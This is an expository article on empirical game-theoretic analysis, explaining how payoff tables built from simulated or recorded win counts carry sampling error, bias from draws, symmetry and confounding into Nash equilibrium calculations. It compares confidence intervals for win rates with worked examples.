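# Estimating Game Payoffs from Simulated Win Counts, and the Error This Brings into Equilibrium Analysis

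## Games whose payoffs are known only through simulation

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complex to write down as equations but that a computer can simulate. The analyst picks a few strategies for each side, runs every pairing through a simulator many times, and enters the average result of each pairing in a table. That table defines a small game, which the analyst can solve with standard game theory. If every run ends in a win for one side and a loss for the other, the average result is the share of runs that the first side won.

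*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2025) surveys applications including auctions, markets, recreational games and cyber-security. The method also suits combat, and Vorobeychik and Porche worked through three scenarios in a simulation tool called MANA in *Game-theoretic methods for analysis of tactical decision-making using agent-based combat simulations*. In all these fields, the payoffs in the table are estimates. A simulated share of wins differs from the true chance of winning, usually by a little, and this error carries over into whatever the analyst computes from the table.

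### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan of play, so a plan for bidding throughout an auction or fighting an entire battle counts as a single choice. With two players, the rule can be written as a payoff matrix, in which one player chooses a row and the other a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where the row and column meet contains the payoffs.

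The matrix below is an invented example, small enough to solve by hand. Each cell gives the true probability that the row side wins when the row and column strategies meet. There are no draws, so the column side's win probability is one minus that number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Row 2** | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The row side wants its win rate to be high, and the column side wants it to be low. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1. The column side would switch to column 2, where the row side wins only 0.40 of the time. The row side would then switch to row 2, raising its win rate to 0.55. The column side would return to column 1, lowering that rate to 0.45, and the row side would return to row 1. One side always gains by switching, so no pair of single strategies is stable.

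The two sides can instead randomise. A pure strategy is a single row or column, played with certainty. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a side's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies it plays with positive probability. When the sides play mixed strategies, the payoff is the average of the cells, weighted by the probability of landing in each. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each side, pure or mixed, such that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

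To find the equilibrium of the example, let the row side play row 1 with probability x and row 2 with probability 1 − x. Its chance of winning is then:

- against column 1: 0.60x + 0.45(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.15x
- against column 2: 0.40x + 0.55(1 − x) = 0.55 − 0.15x

If the column side knew x, it would pick the column with the lower value, so the row side does best to make the lower value as high as possible. The first expression rises with x and the second falls, so the best x is where they are equal. This happens when 0.30x = 0.10, which gives x = 1/3, and both expressions then equal 0.50. If the column side plays column 1 with probability y, row 1 wins with probability 0.40 + 0.20y and row 2 with probability 0.55 − 0.10y. These are equal at y = 1/2, where both are again 0.50. In equilibrium, the row side therefore plays (1/3, 2/3) and the column side plays (1/2, 1/2).

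The same steps work for any two-by-two matrix in which no pair of pure strategies is stable. If the first row is a, b and the second is c, d, and D = a − b − c + d, then x = (d − c)/D, y = (d − b)/D and the win probability is (ad − bc)/D. At equilibrium both rows do equally well for the row side, so it has no reason of its own to prefer one third to any other share. One third is the share that leaves the column side nothing to exploit. Each formula uses all four cells, so an error in one cell will generally shift both sides' mixtures.

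The value of the game is 0.50, which is the highest win probability the row side can guarantee itself and the lowest the column side can hold it to. Without mixing, the row side can guarantee itself only 0.45, by always playing row 2, and the column side can hold it only to 0.55, by always playing column 2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that mixing always closes this gap in a finite two-sided zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* explains that the Nash equilibrium and the minimax solution coincide in such games. The two sides' win probabilities add up to one instead of zero, but subtracting a half from every payoff makes them add up to zero without changing either side's preferences.

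Regret is the usual measure of how far strategies fall short of equilibrium. It is the most that any side could gain by changing its own strategy alone. Regret is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and a choice of strategies with regret of at most epsilon is an epsilon-equilibrium. Suppose both sides in the example choose by tossing a fair coin. The row side wins half the time and cannot improve on that, since both rows give 0.50 against an even mixture of columns. The column side can improve by always playing column 2, which lowers the row side's chance of winning to 0.475. The regret is therefore 0.025, even though the row side wins exactly as often under the coin tosses as it would in equilibrium.

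### Why a win probability can serve as a payoff

Payoffs in game theory represent utilities, numbers that a player wants to make as large as possible on average. A win probability can serve as a payoff when a game ends in either a win or a loss. If a player assigns utility W to winning and a smaller utility L to losing, and wins with probability p, the player's expected utility is pW + (1 − p)L = L + (W − L)p. This increases linearly with p, so the strategy that maximises the chance of winning also maximises expected utility, whatever the values of W and L. *Optimal guessing in ‘Guess Who’* treats the board game Guess Who as a "win-loss" game on this basis.

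Players' attitudes to risk also don't matter when a game has only two outcomes. These attitudes show in how a player ranks a middling outcome against a gamble between a better one and a worse one, and a two-outcome game has no middling outcome. Wooders and Shachat, in *On the Irrelevance of Risk Attitudes in Repeated Two-Outcome Games*, extended the point to series of two-player contests with two outcomes each. If preferences over certain results of the whole series satisfy a monotonicity condition, equilibrium play in each contest is an equilibrium of that contest by itself, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

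*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) applies this idea to real tennis players. It models a point as a two-by-two game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right, the receiver guesses a side, and each cell holds the server's probability of eventually winning the point. Players care about winning the match rather than individual points, but Walker and Wooders had already proved that equilibrium play in contests of this kind means playing every point as if it were the only one.

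Their model predicts that a server who mixes left and right in equilibrium will win equally often in both directions, since otherwise the server would shift towards the better one. Anyone can check this from videotapes of matches. Walker and Wooders examined 40 such point games from ten professional matches, and the two win rates differed significantly at the 5 per cent level in only one, compared with the two expected by chance. The order of the serves fitted the theory less well, since players switched sides too often for a random sequence. Some of the win-rate comparisons also had little power to detect a difference. In one set of points from a 1974 Wimbledon match, Ken Rosewall won 71 per cent of 70 serves to the left and 60 per cent of five serves to the right. With only five serves to the right, the gap of eleven percentage points is very weak evidence of a real difference.

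Walker and Wooders could not fill in the four cells of their matrix because nobody can observe which way the receiver guessed. With a simulator, the analyst can estimate each cell by setting both strategies and counting the wins.

The argument for using win probabilities as payoffs holds only if just two outcomes matter. If draws are possible, or if a victory in which half the army is lost is worth less than one with few losses, each outcome needs its own utility, and the payoff becomes the probability-weighted average of those utilities.

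### The true game and the empirical game

*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) formally defines the simulator, the true game and the empirical game. A simulator takes one strategy from each player and returns a payoff for each. The payoffs vary from run to run because the environment or the strategies involve chance, but they are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average. The true game's payoffs are the simulator's exact expected outcomes, which the analyst never sees. The empirical game has the same players and strategies, but each of its payoffs is an average over the runs actually made. In a contest with a winner and a loser, a run returns 1 to the row player for a win and 0 for a loss, so the expected outcome is the win probability and the average is the win rate (wins divided by runs).

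Filling the whole table takes simulation time proportional to the number of cells. A game between two players with ten strategies each has 100 cells. This count grows exponentially with the number of players, since n players with k strategies each produce k^n combinations, although symmetry between the players can reduce it.

### Origins of the method

An empirical game combines a short list of strategies with payoffs from simulation, and researchers brought the two together around 2000. Wellman and colleagues credit the idea of deliberately restricting a game's set of strategies to *Empirical Game Theoretic Models* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 2000). A 1998 working paper by the same economists, with the same title, had proposed a "constrained strategic equilibrium", in which limiting what the players may choose makes it possible to compute a solution with the help of Monte Carlo simulation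 (repeated random trials).

The earliest game model estimated by simulation that Wellman and colleagues could identify is in Walsh's University of Michigan doctoral thesis, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001). Walsh studied auctions in which firms' bids determine whether a supply chain forms and which firms belong to it. He simulated combinations of bidding strategies from one adjustable family, estimated their payoffs, and looked for approximate Nash equilibria among them. He later joined a group at IBM studying pricing and bidding games with up to twenty participants and three rule-of-thumb strategies. In a joint 2002 paper, he and the group were the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games derived from simulation.

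Wellman (2006) named the approach in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The word "empirical" distinguished it from the game theory of the time, which worked mostly by deduction from a fully specified model. Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2008) already use the name as an established term in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games*. The subject is also called "simulation-based games", as in the title of an overview by Vorobeychik and Wellman (2009), *Strategic analysis with simulation-based games*.

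### Three departures from reality

Wellman and colleagues list three ways in which an empirical game differs from the situation the analyst cares about. The simulator is a model and may represent the situation inaccurately. The table includes only some of the strategies the players could use and may simplify in other ways, such as treating a long sequence of moves as one choice. And the payoffs come from a limited number of noisy runs.

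More runs reduce only the sampling noise. If a combat simulator overstates a weapon's range, a million more runs will give a very precise estimate of the wrong win probability. How much the simulator's own error matters depends on the game being simulated. A board game simulator can follow the rules exactly, so it need not introduce any error of this kind.

Leaving strategies out of the simulation is a separate problem, as an example in the survey by Wellman and colleagues shows. Three bidders compete in three auctions held one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of the value the next good would add to the goods already won. After 10,000 simulations of every distinct combination, the only pure-strategy equilibrium has all three bidding 0.3. Each then earns 51.5 on average, while a bidder who moves alone to 0.5 earns 44.2 and one who moves alone to 0.7 earns 28.9. A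 bidder using a fourth fraction, 0.4, against two bidders at 0.3 earns 50.48, so the equilibrium still holds when that strategy is added. More simulations of the original three strategies could not show whether it would also hold if 0.2 were added.

Sampling error remains even when the simulator is perfect and the list of strategies is complete. Suppose an analyst who does not know the true matrix of the two-by-two example runs each cell 100 times. The row side wins 57 and 43 runs in the cells of row 1, and 49 and 52 in the cells of row 2. Each count is within four wins of the number expected from the true probabilities. Yet in the equilibrium of the resulting table, the row side plays row 1 with probability 0.18 instead of the correct 0.33. The column side's probability of playing column 1 moves much less, from 0.50 to 0.53, and the computed value of 0.504 is almost exactly right. These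 mixtures form a spurious equilibrium, one that holds in the empirical game but not in the true game. If both sides adopted them, the column side could switch to always playing column 1 and cut the row side's true chance of winning from 0.499 to 0.476.

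## Estimating one payoff from a count of wins

The spurious equilibrium in the last example came from small errors in four cells. Each error arose in the same way, so we follow only one cell here. The analyst picks the two strategies, fixes the number of games, N, in advance, runs them, and counts the row side's wins, W. The analyst then enters the win rate W/N in the table in place of the unknown win probability p.

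### The win rate and its sampling error

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the expected payoff is the probability of winning, p. The expected number of wins W in N games is Np, so the win rate W/N is an unbiased estimate of p.

The variance measures how far the win rate tends to stray from p in any one experiment. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the variance of one game's score is p − p², or p(1 − p). Variances of independent games add up, which gives W a variance of Np(1 − p). Dividing W by N divides its variance by N², so:

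Variance of W/N = p(1 − p)/N

The standard error is the square root of this. In row 1, column 1 of the example, p is 0.60, so the standard error for 100 games is 4.9 percentage points. The 57 wins in that cell were three short of the expected 60, which is an ordinary result because the gap is less than one standard error.

When N is large, about 95 per cent of win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table shows this margin for p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest.

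| Games | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | ±21.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Cutting the margin to a tenth takes a hundred times as many games. The p(1 − p) term barely reduces the margin for closely matched strategies, since the margin at p = 0.3 or 0.7 is only 8 per cent smaller than at 0.5.

A player choosing between strategies cares about the difference between two cells, and that difference carries the errors of both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. For two independent sets of games it reduces to:

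n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

Here n is the number of games in each cell and δ is the difference the analyst wants to detect. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, which is called the power. For a five-point difference between two win probabilities near one half, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5/0.0025, or about 1,570 games in each cell. A table of ten strategies against ten would need about 157,000 games.

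The 100 games per cell in the earlier example are far too few to detect its payoff differences reliably. In row 2, the column side prefers column 1 by ten percentage points (0.45 against 0.55). With 100 games in each cell, that difference would be statistically significant only about 30 per cent of the time. Reaching 80 per cent would take about 390 games in each cell.

### When a thousand games are worth fewer

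The variance formula holds when the games are independent and their number does not depend on their results. If early results determine how long a cell is simulated, even W/N can be biased.

Some games may be easier to win than others. In a card game, one shuffle may give the row side a near-certain win and the next a near-certain loss. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) proved in *Seeding for Success* that the formula still holds as long as every game uses a fresh random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its shuffles and dice rolls. Suppose each seed gives its game a different win probability, and these probabilities average p over all seeds. Each game still scores 1 with overall probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has variance p(1 − p). The argument also covers deterministic strategies, for which the seed determines the winner.

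Repetition is more damaging. Two deterministic programs playing chess will produce the same game every time, so a thousand runs hold no more information than one. *A New Challenge* (2020), a study of the board game Tetris Link, reports a less obvious case. Various strategies played against themselves 10,000 times to measure the advantage of moving first. With two carefully tuned strategies, the first player won 71.9 and 68.4 per cent of games. The binomial formula gives each figure a margin of error below one percentage point, but the 10,000 games contained only seven different openings in one case and 29 in the other. With a more random strategy, the first player won just under 48 per cent.

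Some experiments fall in between and run several games on each seed. If there are 100 seeds with ten games each, and the results of any two games on the same seed have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the win rate is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times the binomial figure. The 1,000 games then estimate the win rate about as precisely as 526 independent games would. Miller handles such groups with a clustered standard error. Its square is the usual variance plus a sum divided by N², where the sum adds up the product of the two deviations from the mean for every pair of results in the same group. In a reading test for language models, where many questions share one passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the naive one.

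### Four intervals for a win rate

Analysts who report a win rate usually want an interval around it. A procedure for computing 95 per cent confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true p in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. The percentage that actually contain p is the procedure's coverage. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle the standard error's dependence on the unknown p.

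The **Wald interval** is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), where p̂ = W/N is the win rate, substituted for p in the standard error. It treats the win rate as normally distributed and the estimated standard error as exact.

The **Wilson interval** keeps the normal curve but drops the substitution. It collects every candidate value of p for which the observed win rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, working out the standard error afresh from each candidate. Solving the resulting quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives:

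(W + z²/2)/(N + z²) ± [z/(N + z²)] × √(W(N − W)/N + z²/4)

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** uses exact binomial probabilities rather than a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the p at which the chance of W or more wins is 2.5 per cent, and its upper limit is the p at which the chance of W or fewer wins is 2.5 per cent. Coverage is at least 95 per cent if the count is binomial.

**Hoeffding's bound** holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, so the count need not be binomial. The chance that the average of N scores differs from its expected value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). Setting this bound to 5 per cent gives a margin of √(1.844/N), whatever the win rate.

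| Method | 57 wins in 100 | 0 wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 47.3% to 66.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 47.2% to 66.3% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 46.7% to 66.9% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Hoeffding | 43.4% to 70.6% | 0% to 30.4% |

With 57 wins in 100 games, the choice among the Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals hardly matters. With no wins in 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval shrinks to a single point at zero and wrongly implies that the strategy can never win. A strategy that wins 10 per cent of its games would lose 20 in a row about one time in eight, and the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals both include a 10 per cent win rate.

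The Wald interval's coverage can also fall below its nominal level when p is far from 0 and 1. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the standard comparison of these methods, gives exact coverage for many combinations of N and p. At p = 0.5, a nominal 95 per cent Wald interval has coverage of 95.1 per cent with 17 trials, 90.4 per cent with 18 and 91.9 per cent with 40. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2 per cent at p = 0.106 and 91.1 per cent at p = 0.107. These jumps occur because W is a whole number, so a tiny change in p or N can stop the interval for one likely count from containing the true value. Textbooks often allow the Wald interval when the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five or ten. Forty trials at p = 0.5 pass that test, with 20 of each, but coverage is still only 91.9 per cent.

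Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval that performs similarly, for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they preferred the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two wins and two losses to the record and then applies the Wald formula. They called Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above the stated level and its intervals are wider than necessary.

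The Wilson interval also has poor coverage in some nearly hopeless matchups. When p is about 0.18/N, its coverage in large samples drops to about 84 per cent, because a single win puts the whole interval above the true value. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson for success rates from as few as three runs and describes its coverage as close to nominal even near 0 and 1. That description is fair for coverage averaged over values of p, but it doesn't hold at every value.

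Much of the recent advice on small samples comes from people who test language models and count passed questions as a game analyst counts wins. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each at several sample sizes. With samples of 100, the 95 per cent Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5 per cent of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their nominal coverage even in much smaller samples.

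Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the observed results with replacement, also did badly in the same experiments. They share the Wald interval's problem at the extremes, since redrawing from 20 losses can only produce 20 losses. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations for samples of 15 to 100, also chose the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and advised strongly against the bootstrap for samples smaller than 100. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found the Wald and basic bootstrap intervals the least accurate of those compared.

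Miller recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. That advice is meant for large question sets, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of results, so it conflicts with the other advice less than it seems to. An analyst who runs thousands of games in each cell can use any of these intervals unless the matchup is very lopsided. For tens of games, the Wilson interval is the sensible default.

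Hoeffding's bound is a poor way to describe a single cell. Even at p = 0.5, where it does best, it requires nearly twice as many games as the normal approximation for the same margin, and its interval gets no narrower as p approaches 0 or 1. But it remains valid in small samples and for payoffs other than 0 and 1, as long as those payoffs have known limits and the runs are independent.

### Priors and shrinkage

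An interval shows the uncertainty in a cell, but the equilibrium calculation needs a single number. After no wins in 20 games the win rate supplies a zero, which is almost certainly too low. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior distribution, a statement of which values of p seemed plausible before any games. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, act like wins and losses already on the record. After W wins in N games the updated distribution is Beta(W + a, N − W + b), and its mean is:

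(W + a)/(N + a + b)

With a = b = 1, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. No wins in 20 games then gives an estimate of 1/22, or 4.5 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a = b = ½, adds only one game in total and gives 2.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues recommended the Bayesian interval based on this prior alongside Wilson's. With no wins in 20 games, the Jeffreys interval runs from 0 to 11.7 per cent.

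The updated mean is a weighted average of the win rate, with weight N, and the prior mean a/(a + b), with weight a + b. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results towards the middle. Anglin points out that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is an average of the same kind, with about four extra observations, half of them successes. The limits of the Clopper–Pearson interval also come from Beta distributions, and Bowyer and colleagues describe the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior as a shrunken version of Clopper–Pearson that corrects its excessive width.

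Shrinkage trades bias for variance. If m is the prior mean, the estimate has:

- bias (m − p)(a + b)/(N + a + b)
- variance Np(1 − p)/(N + a + b)²

The variance is always smaller than that of the raw win rate, and the bias grows with the distance between p and m. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and its square root is the typical error. For 20 games and the uniform prior, the typical error at p = 0.5 is 10.2 points, against 11.2 for the raw win rate. At p = 0.95 it is 6.0 points, against 4.9. The uniform prior therefore reduces the typical error when p is between about 0.14 and 0.86, and increases it when the matchup is more one-sided.

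With a stronger prior of a = b = 10, no wins in 20 gives an estimate of 25 per cent. That might be reasonable for strategies known to be near copies of each other, but for most pairs it would give the prior too much weight. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors for this reason, noting that an informative prior can narrow an interval but introduces bias if nothing justifies it.

If every cell has the same number of games and the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change the equilibrium mixtures. It multiplies every entry in the table by one positive constant and adds another, so every comparison between strategies has the same result as before. Only the computed value of the game changes, moving towards the prior mean. The mixtures can change when some cells have fewer games than others, because shrinkage affects those cells more.

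### Scoring draws

So far every game has had a winner. When games can be drawn, the estimated payoff can depend heavily on how the draws are counted, as a set of real results shows. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, studied Pokémon Trading Card Game tournaments, in which players choose their own decks before the event. In 2,067 games between the Gholdengo and Dragapult decks, Gholdengo won 988, lost 813 and drew 266. These games were not simulated, but the arithmetic of draws is the same.

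| Treatment of ties | Gholdengo | Dragapult | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 47.8% | 39.3% | 87.1% |
| One third of a win | 52.1% | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| Half a win | 54.2% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Left out | 54.9% | 45.1% | 100% |

Ramos and Soria count a tie as a third of a win, because the tournaments award three match points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. With that scoring, the two sides' payoffs add up to 95.7 per cent instead of 100. The game is no longer constant-sum, because a tie gives the two players two points between them and a win gives three. Two opponents would do better to win one game each than to tie twice. The minimax theorem therefore no longer applies directly, and the analyst needs a separate payoff table for each side. Even a deck facing itself scores less than half. The Dragapult deck, with 1,374 wins on each side and 97 ties, scores 49.4 per cent.

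Counting a tie as half a win restores the constant sum. *CoArena* (2026), which rates computer-use agents from pairwise comparisons, calls this the standard approximation. It also mentions the alternative of a statistical model with a separate parameter for ties, which makes sense when ties are frequent enough to estimate that parameter. Like any payoff, the weight of a tie should reflect what the players want. A third fits players who care about match points, and a half fits those who regard a tie as midway between winning and losing.

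Leaving ties out is riskier than it looks from the similar figures in the table, because it estimates the chance of winning only among games that somebody wins. A cautious strategy with two wins, one loss and 97 ties would score 67 per cent, although its results are barely better than even.

Counting only wins can mislead in the other direction. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) reports games in which the chess program Stockfish played itself at different strength settings. White's share of wins fell from 51.0 per cent at the lowest setting to 42.4 per cent at the highest. Most of this apparent decline came from wins turning into draws, as the overall share of draws rose from 1.1 to 16.2 per cent and White's expected score fell only from 53.4 to 51.8 per cent.

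Draws also change the variance. A half-point lies nearer the average than a 0 or a 1 does, so it adds less spread. If s is the average score and t the share of ties, the variance of one game's score is s(1 − s) − t/4. For Gholdengo, s is 0.542 and t is 0.129, which gives 0.216, compared with 0.248 from the binomial formula. The correct standard error is 1.02 points instead of 1.10. Miller found the same mistake in published results for language models, where applying the binomial formula to fractional scores made the error bars too wide. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues limit their binomial result to games in which draws are rare. Computing the variance from the scores themselves avoids the mistake. The Clopper–Pearson guarantee no longer applies when the count includes half-points, but Hoeffding's bound still holds.

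### Pooling a cell with its mirror image

Some tables contain the same matchup twice. If both sides choose from the same list of strategies, the row side plays A against B in one cell and B against A in another. Wellman and colleagues define a two-player game as symmetric when both sides have the same strategies and swapping the players swaps their payoffs. In a symmetric game with no draws, A's win probability in the first cell is one minus B's win probability in the second, so the analyst can add A's wins from both cells and divide by the total number of games. If each cell has N games with its own random seeds, pooling halves the variance of the estimate without requiring more games.

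Symmetry also fixes the diagonal cells, where a strategy plays against itself, at 0.5. Ten strategies therefore need 45 estimates instead of 100. The two-by-two example still needs all four estimates because its rows and columns stand for different strategies.

Pooling only helps if the two cells hold different games. In the Pokémon data, the Dragapult–Gholdengo and Gholdengo–Dragapult cells record the same 2,067 games from opposite sides, so combining them adds no data. Ramos and Soria average the cells to make the game constant-sum again, using the midpoint of Gholdengo's payoff and one minus Dragapult's. They note that the weight of a tie cancels out of this calculation. Whatever the weight, the midpoint is (W + T/2)/N, where T is the number of ties, so each tie counts as half a win. For Gholdengo the midpoint is 54.2 per cent. The tournament's own tie weight of a third therefore has no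 effect on the averaged table.

A first-mover advantage breaks the symmetry. *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* (2024) describes a program that played 10,000 games of that board game against itself, and the first player won 66.8 per cent of them. If the row side always moves first, the correct entry for this program against itself is near 0.668, and pooling would replace it with 0.5. A smaller advantage can still matter. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports 10,000 self-play games of Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. White won 4,935, drew 1,623 and lost 3,442, a score of 57.5 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent in ordinary chess.

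Whether the analyst may pool in such games depends on when the players learn who moves first. If they know before choosing a strategy, moving first and moving second are different roles, and the mirror cells must stay separate. If a coin toss decides after they have chosen, each strategy has to cover both roles, and its payoff is the average of its payoffs in each. That average should weight the roles equally even when the numbers of games differ. Suppose A beats B in 210 of 300 games when moving first and in 38 of 100 when moving second. The win rates are 70 and 38 per cent, so the payoff is 54 per cent. Dividing total wins by total games would give 62 per cent, which is too high because A moved first in three quarters of the games.

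## Win rates when the players chose the strategies themselves

Many payoff tables come from games in which the players chose their own strategies, such as online matches, tournaments, professional sport, and simulations where the programs make the choice. The analyst sorts these games by the pair of strategies used and divides the row side's wins by the number of games in each cell. This conditional frequency estimates the row side's chance of winning when the two strategies happen to meet, which may differ from its chance of winning if the analyst had assigned them.

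### A random number of games in each cell

The two chances are equal if the choice of strategies carries no other information about who will win. In that case, if N games land in a cell, the number of wins is binomial, just as if the analyst had ordered N games. The win rate is therefore an unbiased estimate of p whenever the cell isn't empty.

The variance changes because N is now random. For a given N it is still p(1 − p)/N, and averaging over the possible non-zero counts gives:

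Variance of W/N = p(1 − p) × (average of 1/N)

The average of 1/N exceeds one over the average N, because falling short of the average by some number of games raises the variance more than exceeding it by the same number lowers it. If a cell is equally likely to receive 5 games or 15, the average N is 10 but the average of 1/N is 0.133, so the variance is a third higher than with exactly 10 games. When many games each have a small chance of landing in the cell, N roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the increase is 29 per cent for an average of 5 games, 13 per cent for 10 and 1 per cent for 100.

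This extra variance matters mainly for planning. After the games are played, the analyst knows N and can use it to compute an ordinary standard error or confidence interval.

Averaging players' win rates can give a biased estimate when their results affect whether they keep using a strategy. Suppose a new strategy wins half its games, and everyone who tries it quits after losing the first game but plays a second after winning. Half the players finish with a win rate of zero, a quarter with 50 per cent and a quarter with 100 per cent, so the average player's win rate is 37.5 per cent. Dividing total wins by total games avoids this bias in a large sample, because the players average 0.75 wins in 1.5 games, or 50 per cent.

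### Empty cells

If the row players pick one strategy 2.3 per cent of the time, and the column players independently pick another just as often, the two strategies meet in 0.023 × 0.023, or about 0.053 per cent, of games. In 1,000 games they meet 0.53 times on average, and the chance that they never meet is (1 − 0.000529)^1000, or about 59 per cent. It would take about 5,700 games for a 95 per cent chance of at least one meeting, and about 189,000 for an average of 100 meetings.

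A matchup with no recorded games has no win rate, and entering zero would wrongly treat it as a certain loss for the row player. The analyst can merge similar strategies, drop the rare ones, or fit a model that predicts the missing cell from the others. Dropping a strategy is risky even when good players avoid it. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching strategies alone, and checking this requires payoffs for strategies that hardly anyone uses.

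*Colonel Blotto On Facebook* (Kohli, Bachrach and colleagues, 2012) shows how few games each pair of strategies can get when players choose for themselves. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. In the Facebook version, each side had 100 troops to divide among five battlefields, and 632 people played 1,883 games. They used 1,402 different allocations, even ignoring the order of the battlefields. At least 99.8 per cent of the nearly one million possible pairings never occurred. The two most popular allocations, 34-33-33-0-0 and 20-20-20-20-20, made up about 7 and 6 per cent of all choices. With random pairing, they would have met about 17 times.

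Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, built several small payoff matrices for the allocations that people used on Facebook. They calculated each payoff by averaging over the possible orders of the troops instead of counting wins, because the rules determine the winner once both allocations are placed. For example, when 35-35-10-10-10 plays 33-33-32-1-1, the two 35s always win their battlefields, and at least one 10 must win a third by facing a 1. This fails only when both 1s face the 35s, which happens in one ordering out of ten, so the payoff is 0.9.

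The overall success figures in the Facebook data are not cell payoffs either. Kohli and colleagues list 36-35-24-3-2 as the strongest allocation, although it appears only once in the data. Its "win proportion" of 0.74 is the share of all submitted allocations that it would beat. Tuyls and colleagues calculate its payoff against one particular rival, 37-37-21-3-2, as only 0.33.

### When better players prefer one strategy

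More games will eventually fill a cell, but they cannot correct a win rate that mixes the strength of a strategy with the skill of the people who choose it, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose strategies A and B are equally good, strong players beat weak ones 70 per cent of the time, and players of equal skill each win half their games. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the people who use A are strong, compared with 20 per cent of those who use B. If opponents meet at random, the games between A and B divide up as follows.

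| A's player | B's player | Share of games | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | 64% | 70% |
| Strong | Strong | 16% | 50% |
| Weak | Weak | 16% | 50% |
| Weak | Strong | 4% | 30% |

A's overall win rate is 62 per cent. With 10,000 games the 95 per cent margin of error is about one point, so the analyst's estimate would be precise but twelve points too high. In this example, the bias equals the strong players' edge over an even contest (20 points) times the difference between the two shares of strong players (0.6).

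In the two-by-two example from the first section, suppose strong players favour row 1 and raise both of its win rates by five points, to 0.65 and 0.45. The row side's computed equilibrium mixture doesn't change, but the column side's probability of playing column 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because column 2 is the better reply to row 1, which now looks stronger than it is. A row player who noticed this could win 51.7 per cent of games, instead of 50, by always playing row 2.

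Differences in skill can also lower a popular strategy's win rate if beginners copy whatever is popular. In the Pokémon tournament data, Ramos and Soria find that the most popular deck would reach an expected win rate of 50 per cent if its results were 3.4 points better in every matchup. They consider a uniform skill gap of more than five points unlikely, but this does not rule out a gap of 3.4 points.

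Player skill can confound win rates in this way only if it can affect the result after the players have chosen their strategies. This can't happen in Blotto when each strategy is a full allocation, because the troops on each battlefield decide the winner. But if all orderings of the same five numbers are merged into one strategy, skill in choosing the order can still matter. The Facebook players put an average of 22.1 troops on the middle battlefield and 17.8 on the first, so an opponent who noticed could gain by ordering the same troops differently. Tuyls and colleagues also analyse recorded games between versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with between 63 and 133 games for the pairings whose counts they report. In these games the program is itself the strategy, so there is no separate player whose skill could distort the win rate.

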